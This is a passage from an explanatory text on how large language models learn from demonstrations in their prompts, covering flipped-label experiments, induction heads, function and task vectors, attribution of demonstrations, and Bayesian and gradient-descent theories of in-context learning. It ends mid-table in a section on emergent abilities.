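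Training a model to follow instructions made it rely more on what labels ordinarily mean, so flipped labels in the prompt changed its answers less. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, but the versions with instruction training never did worse than guessing.

All these models are long out of date. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipping test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are some of the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all measured against the true labels.

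| Task | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meaning of a label, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracies are more informative. On SST-2, the model followed the flipped labels 52.6% of the time, which is about chance level. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so more flipped demonstrations might well have produced a full reversal.

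The duplicate-question task gave an unusual result, because eight demonstrations with every label wrong raised accuracy by 31 points. The model must have learned something from them other than the rule their labels implied, perhaps just what the task was.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and answers from its training. In task learning, it picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the prompt. A model that only recognises tasks doesn't use the pairing of reviews and labels, so

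$$p_\theta\bigl(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\bigr) = p_\theta\bigl(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\bigr).$$

They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels. To measure learning, they removed all wording that hinted at the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. In the film example, favourable reviews might be labelled 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next, so the model could work out which to use only from how the prompt paired reviews with symbols.

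On 16 datasets, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, recognised tasks well enough to beat guessing by about 10 points. Task recognition hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations, but task learning improved with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers for labels as with the real labels. Lu and colleagues could not get the same model to follow flipped labels; its accuracy fell to the level of guessing but no lower. Models seem to learn new labels more easily than they reverse the meaning of old ones.

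Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse where they competed more. But the two may be harder to separate than the tests suggest. Pan and colleagues note that a large model might map the arbitrary symbols back to concepts it already has, which would be an elaborate kind of recognition. In the film example, the link between praise and the symbol 0 can only come from the prompt, but the ability to tell praise from criticism almost certainly comes from the parameters, so an explanation that includes only one of them would be wrong.

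### Order and format

Early work on GPT-3 found that reordering the same demonstrations could change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Order Matters*, 2025) measured this effect on fourteen open models and on GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. For each task, they used ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten different orders. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 points, and changing the demonstrations gave 2.3. With a standard deviation of 2.0, accuracy across ten random orders would typically span about 6 points, which is much less than in the early results but not negligible. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations. Li and colleagues did not test any full-size commercial model.

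An average can hide changes in individual answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the models' average margin for the right answer unchanged, although their attention favoured later demonstrations. For the fifth review, the analyst can run all 24 orders of the four demonstrations, as *Delta-KNN* (2025) did for prompts about detecting Alzheimer's disease. If the model answers "positive" in 23 of them, the order explains little, but if it does so in only 13, an explanation based only on the word "superb" omits the important effect of the order.

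The answer format can matter far more than the order. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether Qwen3-4B could find the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" applies to, given ten demonstrations and no instruction. It was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the words, 69.8% when it had to put brackets around them, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word, and never when it had to write a string of zeros and ones. A model that can copy out the phrase should be able to give its last word, so the one-word demonstrations may not have made the task clear. The string of digits requires careful counting. These failures therefore don't show that the model can't tell what a negation applies to.

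### Hundreds of demonstrations

Newer models accept much longer prompts. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Chen, Ng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 demonstrations that included images. Both models did better than with fewer than 100 demonstrations, and on many datasets Gemini was still improving at the maximum. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Bertsch and colleagues also found that performance kept improving as demonstrations were added, especially in tasks with many possible labels, and became less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations.

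This stability doesn't extend to reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 demonstrations, each with a worked chain of thought for the maths and detective-story tasks. They tested each set in five random orders. As they added demonstrations, the spread in accuracy across orders shrank for classification but grew for the reasoning tasks. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the spread, though the pattern held on a second sample of demonstrations.

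More worked examples in the prompt helped reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 but often harmed models not trained for reasoning, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% to 73.1% when it was given 128 examples instead of 16, while its written reasoning became 24% shorter. So when the prompt supplies more of the method, the written reasoning may contain less of it, and someone who reads only the reasoning could miss where the method came from.

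### Scoring demonstrations like training examples

To measure how much one past loan influenced the lender's trees, an analyst can remove it, train the model again and compare the predictions. Demonstrations allow the same test without any training. If $v(S)$ is the output when the prompt contains only the demonstrations in $S$, the score of demonstration $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } i).$$

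Here $v$ could be the log-odds of "positive" for the fifth review, which explains one answer, or the accuracy on 500 other reviews, which explains how good the prompt is. Each score takes one extra run of the model for the log-odds, or 500 extra runs for the accuracy. This is an advantage over scoring conventional training data. Scoring is also probably worthwhile for long prompts, because work by Wan and colleagues, cited by Chung and colleagues, found that a subset of influential demonstrations accounts for much of the benefit.

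Removing one demonstration at a time goes wrong when several make the same point. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats its demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task that they share. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the model's odds between a task $t$ and its alternative $t'$ as

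$$\log\frac{p(t \mid C)}{p(t' \mid C)} = \log\frac{p(t)}{p(t')} + \log\frac{p(C \mid t)}{p(C \mid t')}.$$

The first term on the right comes from the parameters and the second from the prompt. Suppose a model gives the flipped rule a probability of 0.10 before it sees any demonstrations, and each flipped demonstration triples the odds. Four demonstrations raise the probability to 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and then 0.90. Removing any one of them lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75, so each gets a score of 0.15. These scores add up to 0.60, although the four together raised the probability by 0.80. Shapley values would give each of them 0.20. With eight demonstrations the probability is 0.999, and removing one lowers it by only 0.003, so every demonstration looks irrelevant although together they reversed the answer. Measuring the effect in log-odds avoids this problem, because each demonstration adds $\log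 3$ however many others there are.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows an S-shaped curve over up to 128 demonstrations, as in this example, but that later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones. Liu argues that some results don't fit the Bayesian account at all. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer. Liu thinks a Bayesian learner should treat such labels as uninformative. But such a learner could also reasonably infer that the task is to answer with one of the five words.

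The comparison with training data breaks down in other ways:

- **Wrong labels.** A classifier trained from scratch on random labels learns nothing useful, but a prompt with random labels can work almost as well as a correct one. Fully flipped labels reverse the pattern. In a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning coped much better with them than prompting did.
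- **Order.** Shapley values assume that $v(S)$ depends only on which demonstrations are present. If their order matters too, four demonstrations give 65 different prompts instead of 16, and eight give 109,601 instead of 256. An analyst has to fix one order or average over a sample of them.
- **Similarity.** One might expect the demonstrations most like the new case to be the most useful. Chung and colleagues found this for customers' questions to a bank, but in maths and detective stories the most similar demonstrations did worse than the least similar or an unselected set. Two geometry problems can look alike and need different methods.

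### Conversations, documents and agents

The same difficulty arises whenever a model adapts to what it has just read, even though few people now type out four labelled reviews. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from any context. In a long conversation, an early request such as "keep your answers short" remains part of the task for every later answer, and the model's own replies act as demonstrations of how to reply. Bigelow and colleagues wrote their demonstrations as exchanges between a user and an assistant, and enough of them shifted the model into a different persona. After sixty such exchanges, there may be no single message that explains the shift, for the same reason that each of the eight flipped labels scored close to zero.

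When a system searches a database before it answers, the context depends on the question, so the model computes $f_\theta(x; C(x))$. A small change to $x$ can then bring in different documents. If the lender's applicant describes her business as a café instead of a restaurant, the chatbot may receive a different lending policy. ContextCite scores the sentences in the documents it is given, so it can show which sentence of the policy mattered, but not that the word "restaurant" caused the policy to be retrieved. A retrieved document that should only supply evidence can also set the task, as prompt injection shows.

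An agent, an LLM that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a database, writes much of its own context. If $a_t$ is its action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the tool returns, then

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = (C_t, a_t, o_t).$$

An agent's later inputs include its own earlier outputs, so there is no longer a separate $x$. Suppose the lender's agent writes "income not confirmed" at step 5 and recommends a refusal at step 40. An attribution method applied to step 40 might well point to that note. But the model wrote the note, so the analyst also has to explain step 5, which may depend on something the agent looked up at step 3.

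She also has to decide how to remove the note. She could delete only the note and rerun step 40, which measures its direct effect. Or she could delete it and rerun everything from step 6. Without the note, the agent might never have searched for the applicant's payslips, and it would then have a different file by step 40. The second test is closer to what people mean when they ask whether the note caused the refusal. Testing one note this way takes 35 steps, or 700 if she repeats the run 20 times to average out the randomness.

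Tong and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the search. They treat an agent's job as a chain of familiar subtasks, each with its own demonstrations, and prove that the final error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. With 40 steps and a 1% error at each, the final error is at most 40%, but one badly understood step can contribute more than all the others together. In their experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters added seven-digit numbers by following a fixed plan. When the plan included operations the model could not do reliably, it did worse than when it answered directly. An analyst might therefore learn more by finding the weakest step than by scoring every sentence in the final context. But their main result assumes that the model is given only the information needed for the current step. Many agents keep their whole history in context, so an old instruction can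 affect a step to which it doesn't apply.

The model's internal representation of the task also changes as it reads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell et al., 2025) reports that the general kind of task can be read from the activations throughout the context. But a representation that can transfer the task to another copy of the model, without the full prompt, appears only at certain tokens and sometimes covers just one subtask. An analyst who inspects an agent's activations at an arbitrary point in its run could therefore identify the kind of task and still miss the representation the model uses to carry it out.

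## What happens inside a model when it learns from its prompt?

The simplest thing a model can learn from a prompt is that part of it repeats. If a page about a loan applicant mentions "Mrs Okafor" once, "Okafor" is a good guess for what follows the next "Mrs". The model can make this guess even if the name never appeared in its training text, because the prompt contains it. Researchers know in some detail how small transformers do this, but it is less clear how much of in-context learning in large ones works the same way.

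### Copying what came next last time

Call "Mrs" A and "Okafor" B, and suppose each is a single token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe two attention heads in different layers that together complete A B … A with B:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. B's position now holds a mark for "preceded by A".
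2. When the model reaches the second A, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this mark.
3. The key at B's position contains the mark, so the later head attends to B.
4. The later head copies B to the current position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. Ordinary one-layer transformers don't develop induction heads, because a head in an earlier layer has to add the marks first. These steps are hard to trace through the weights of large models, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and make that token more probable as the next prediction.

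"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that a looser type of induction head, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning in large models. In a prompt with four labelled film reviews, for example, such a head could match a fifth, unlabelled review to the favourable ones and copy their label.

To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed in the same short stretch of training in which this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on average. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key,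 which meant step 1 no longer needed a separate head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use their context much better, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gap.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they describe this evidence as correlational. Training might have produced several abilities at once that need two layers to work together, and induction heads might only be the easiest to detect. A model can also get better at predicting the 500th token just by reusing names and phrases from earlier in the text, which is different from learning a task from labelled reviews.

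### A vector that stands for the task

A model can't complete the antonym prompt "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" by literal copying, because "dirty" appears nowhere in it. The model has to represent the relation between the words in each pair. In 2023, two teams extracted such representations and used them to make models perform tasks without demonstrations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of a few attention heads:

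1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that they no longer show the task, and run the model again.
3. During this second run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Do this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
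5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for the task in question.

With $\mathcal{A}$ the set of heads kept and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

To use it, the researchers add it to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at the last token of a new prompt, at one layer about a third of the way through the model:

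$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_t.$$

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they used only 10 of the 448 heads. The table shows average accuracy on six simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities. It covers only questions the model answered correctly when given ten demonstrations, so each number is roughly a share of the model's few-shot performance.

| Model | No demonstrations | With the vector | Shuffled answers | With the vector |
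|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector works better with shuffled answers than with no demonstrations, probably because a shuffled prompt still shows what form the answer should take, so the vector has to supply only the relation. It also works in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's antonym vector to the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the share of continuations with the right antonym rose from 0.3% to 67.7%.

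Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method that doesn't require a search for heads. Suppose the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where the plum is only a placeholder. They record the whole residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer and call it the task vector $\theta$. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's residual stream at that layer:

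$$h_L \leftarrow \theta.$$

The vector $\theta$ is now the model's only source of information about the task. Across 18 tasks, seven open models given this vector kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, whereas without it they reached only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues also gave a model demonstrations of one task together with the vector for another. When the demonstrations showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising letters, the model's output matched the vector's task 77% of the time. In a similar test with verb forms, it did so 95% of the time. This suggests that the later layers rely mostly on the vector and largely ignore the demonstrations. However, all these tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues do not explain how the model computes the vector.

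### Which heads matter more?

By 2024, researchers had two candidates for the attention heads responsible for in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on how much it behaved like an induction head and how much it contributed to function vectors, then took the top 2% on each score.

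The groups of induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors.

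Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by removing heads of one kind but keeping any that also ranked in the top 2% for the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on prompts with ten demonstrations. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

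Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because the two teams measured in-context learning differently. When Yin and Steinhardt instead compared predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank with scale. Induction heads therefore help a model use a long text, but they seem to contribute little to learning a task from demonstrations.

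Two features of the experiment favour function-vector heads. First, Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads matter for few-shot accuracy, even though the final test used different tasks. Second, the function-vector heads they spared also had fairly high induction scores, so these heads may have continued some of the copying.

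Yin and Steinhardt followed the training of seven models and found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, which copy, help a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They also consider that some heads may perform both functions, which would make their induction scores fall as they take on the second.

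### Heads that cancel out and heads that stand in for each other

Some function-vector heads make the right answer less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, four demonstrations of a hidden rule about pairs of digits, such as answering A if the digits add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Among the heads that responded to the demonstrations' labels, some raised the probability of the right answer ("writers") and others lowered it ("cancellers").

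Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model on the first task, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both barely changed them. An analyst who tested only the combined group would conclude that it had no effect, just as SHAP gave zero to the existing loan that helped some applicants and harmed others.

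A head's name describes its role in one task, not a permanent property. A group of heads that acted as cancellers for one of the digit rules supported the correct answers when Wang tested it on antonyms. Heads that hold back an answer can be useful in general, because they can correct a model's overconfidence in repeating something from its context. These models were also poor at the digit tasks, so stronger models might not contain the same balance. The smallest model's accuracy was 54.6% before the removal and 61.4% after, where guessing gives about 50%.

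A head's effect can also be hard to detect when another head does the same job. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters. They could remove about 70% of its attention heads with little loss of accuracy across 14 tasks. The intact model may still use those heads, since some may matter for other tasks and some may have substitutes.

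Removing one head at a time therefore has the same weakness as removing one demonstration at a time. If either of two heads is enough for a task, both look irrelevant, although the model needs one of them. The rest of the network can also compensate for a removed head, for example when a later head becomes more active.

If removing a head does no harm, that is therefore weak evidence that the head did nothing in the intact model. The procedure of Todd and colleagues partly avoids this problem by starting with a prompt on which the model tends to fail and restoring one head's output. If two heads are substitutes, restoring either one helps, so the test detects both. But if two heads are useful only in combination, restoring one at a time detects neither. To find heads that substitute for, depend on or oppose one another, researchers have to test at least some heads in groups as well as singly.

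### Does the vector represent the concept?

A function vector that produces antonyms may not be the model's general concept of an antonym, because the vector seems to depend on the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations from Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used three kinds of prompt: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, vectors from open and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles, meaning they had hardly anything in common.

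In one test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French antonyms more probable, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, as if an answer option were about to follow.

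Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, whatever the format. Vectors from these heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. But they generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and the top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. The heads that represent the relation most abstractly therefore differ from those that contribute most to producing the answer.

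This fits the earlier finding that function vectors work in many contexts, because Todd and colleagues varied the separators and wording of their prompts but did not switch to multiple choice. Someone who explains an answer with a label such as "the antonym vector" is therefore describing only part of what the vector contains.

### How separate demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, investigated how a model combines several demonstrations into one function vector. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on the query and one demonstration, and extracted a vector $v_i$ for each demonstration in turn. The vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum,

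$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i,$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for all the prompts in a batch. This typically explained at least 87.5% of the variance in the main model they tested, which has 2 billion parameters, and adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without demonstrations worked nearly as well as adding the real one.

This additivity is partly built into attention, since a head's output is always a weighted sum over positions. The more informative finding is that the weights depend on what else is in the prompt. When some demonstrations fitted several tasks and others only one, the heads gave more weight to those that fitted only one. This effect was stronger when information from earlier demonstrations could reach later ones. Under these conditions, a demonstration's contribution changes with the prompt, so an analyst can't measure it once and reuse the result for other prompts.

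### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

A single vector works well for tasks that treat every input in much the same way. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tried harder ones and derived an exact formula for what demonstrations do to one attention head. If $u$ is the head's output with the demonstrations and $u'$ its output when it ignores them, then

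$$u = w\,u' + b,$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that goes to everything except the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. If 70% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, the head keeps 30% of its other output and adds $b$. The formula follows from the fact that attention weights sum to one. It describes one head on one input, and $u'$ still contains any effects that the demonstrations had through earlier layers.

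A function vector adds the same amount to every input without scaling it by $w$. Xiong and colleagues recorded average values of $w$ and $b$ across layers and positions, and applied them to prompts without demonstrations. They call the result a task operator. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
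|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn into capitals | 0% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a word | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Competition maths | 19% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 61% |

On two Llama models, the task vector and the function vector reached accuracies of no more than about 6% on reversing a sequence and 2% on removing duplicates. The demonstrations also affect different token positions for different tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the operator's accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 39% to 9% when Xiong and colleagues stopped applying it to the tokens of the input sequence. For removing duplicates, the positions where the model writes its answer mattered more.

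Yanaka and Yamamoto found a similar limit for negation. Function and task vectors restored most of the models' ability to find a word such as "not", but at most about half of their ability to identify the words it applies to. In later layers, replacing the residual stream worked better than adding to it, possibly because a replacement overwrites what earlier layers computed.

Task information may be compact even when it takes up more than one direction. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts that demonstrated factual relations, then corrupted the demonstrations. Restoring the original activations in only 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, whereas restoring the remaining dimensions recovered none. They do not claim that the whole mechanism is this small.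 Changing a few dimensions can also steer a model in a way that its own computation doesn't use.

### Learning as Bayesian inference

Two theories try to explain why a network trained only to predict text can learn from demonstrations at all. According to Xie and colleagues, it learns to infer what kind of document it is reading, and treats a prompt in the same way. The key equation averages over possible concepts:

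$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

A short biography, for instance, usually gives a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model that has recognised this pattern can continue a list of names and nationalities, even though no biography goes straight from one person's nationality to another person's name.

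Xie and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified world where every training document comes from a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state moves at random at each step and produces a token. The document's concept sets the probabilities of these moves. After $n$ demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ measures how much better or worse the wrong concept explains an average demonstration than the right one does. If $r_n$ settles at −0.7, each demonstration halves the wrong concept's relative weight, and ten reduce it to about a thousandth. The proof requires each demonstration to provide more evidence about the concept than is lost through the unnatural jumps between demonstrations.

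When two concepts are too similar to tell apart, longer demonstrations still reduce the error, so both the texts and the labels carry information. That may help explain why random labels in demonstrations can work nearly as well as correct ones.

The theory also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that the demonstrated task is among the concepts in that text. In Xie and colleagues' own experiments on artificial data, larger models learned better from prompts even when they were no better at predicting the training text. A theory based only on the training text can't explain that difference. Nobody knows what probability a real model gives each task before reading the prompt, so it is easy to choose values afterwards that fit the results. Real models also show signs of departing from ideal inference, such as later demonstrations adding less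 evidence than earlier ones.

### Learning as gradient descent

The other theory is that the network trains a small model of its own while it reads. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network: measure the error on the examples, then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a linear model $y = Wx$ with squared error on $N$ examples, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

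$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{T}.$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can make the prediction that results from this step without changing any parameters. They left out the softmax, so the layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query. If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

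$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x),$$

which is linear attention with $x$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values.

Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3, and the learning rate is 0.4, or 0.2 per demonstration. One step of gradient descent changes the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Attention multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2 to get 3 and 6, then multiplies these by the values 2 and 4 to get 6 and 24. Adding and scaling them gives the same prediction, 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6.

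When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many regression problems, its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no choice of weights for such a layer does better on this kind of data. Trained networks with more layers outperformed plain gradient descent.

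Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used transformers with the normal softmax and up to 16 layers, also trained only on regression. When the data contained no noise, the predictions closely matched ordinary least squares, the case $\lambda = 0$ of ridge regression:

$$w^{*} = (X^{T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}y.$$

Here $X$ and $y$ contain the demonstrations' inputs and outputs, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Researchers could also read approximate values of these weights from the later layers' activations, which is some evidence that the network represents a small model.

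None of these networks learned from ordinary text. A proof that attention can carry out gradient descent doesn't show that models learn to do this from pretraining on web pages and books, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of a complex process. For a task such as finding antonyms, it isn't obvious what the small model's weights would be, though Hendel and colleagues suggest that the task vector serves as those weights. Real models also give different answers when the same demonstrations are reordered, whereas the sum in the formula doesn't depend on their order.

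### Do the theories compete?

For simple regression problems, the two theories can give identical answers. Take the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 again, and suppose the outputs contain noise with a variance of 1. A Bayesian whose prior for the weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 estimates the weight as 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, and predicts 5 for the input 3. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives the same estimate, and so does one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of one third. Tang and colleagues show that the Bayesian and ridge estimates agree in general for linear problems with normally distributed noise, if $\lambda$ has the right value.

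In such cases the theories describe the model at different levels. Bayesian inference determines which prediction follows from the evidence, gradient descent is one procedure for computing it, and attention heads carry out that procedure. Akyürek and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished such levels. Xie and colleagues' experiments support the distinction, because LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, also learned from prompts when trained on the same artificial data.

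The theories conflict in some cases. With several correlated inputs, for example, one gradient step generally doesn't reach the Bayesian estimate. Akyürek and colleagues found that the method that best matched their transformers depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data, and that large, deep transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors. So even after the same training, a small transformer might behave more like a few steps of gradient descent, and a larger one more like full Bayesian inference.

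Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads are a special case of learning by gradient descent. The formula requires each input and its output to be at the same position, but in a prompt they are separate tokens. They found that trained transformers combine each pair in an early layer and then learn from the pairs in later layers. The early step resembles what the head that marks each token with its predecessor does. They showed this in small networks trained on regression, so it is still not known whether function-vector heads in an LLM do anything similar.

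## Do new abilities appear suddenly, and can they be explained?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, but the finished model could also pick up tasks from demonstrations. The lender's decision trees can't develop unexpected abilities like this, because they output only a repayment score, however many loans they learn from. An LLM can output any text, so a larger model or a longer training run may bring abilities that its developers didn't plan and haven't tested for.

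The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of accuracy against training compute, the line stays near the level of guessing and then rises well above it. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part.

| Ability | First seen in | Parameters |
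|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Gaining from a chain of thought on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

Wei and colleagues note that better training data can bring out these abilities in smaller models. Failure at one size also doesn't mean that a larger model will fail. When GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the word-sense test, its developers suspected its architecture, but PaLM, a larger model, later succeeded without the changes they had suggested.

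### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gets a point only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

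| Each token right | Tokens right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
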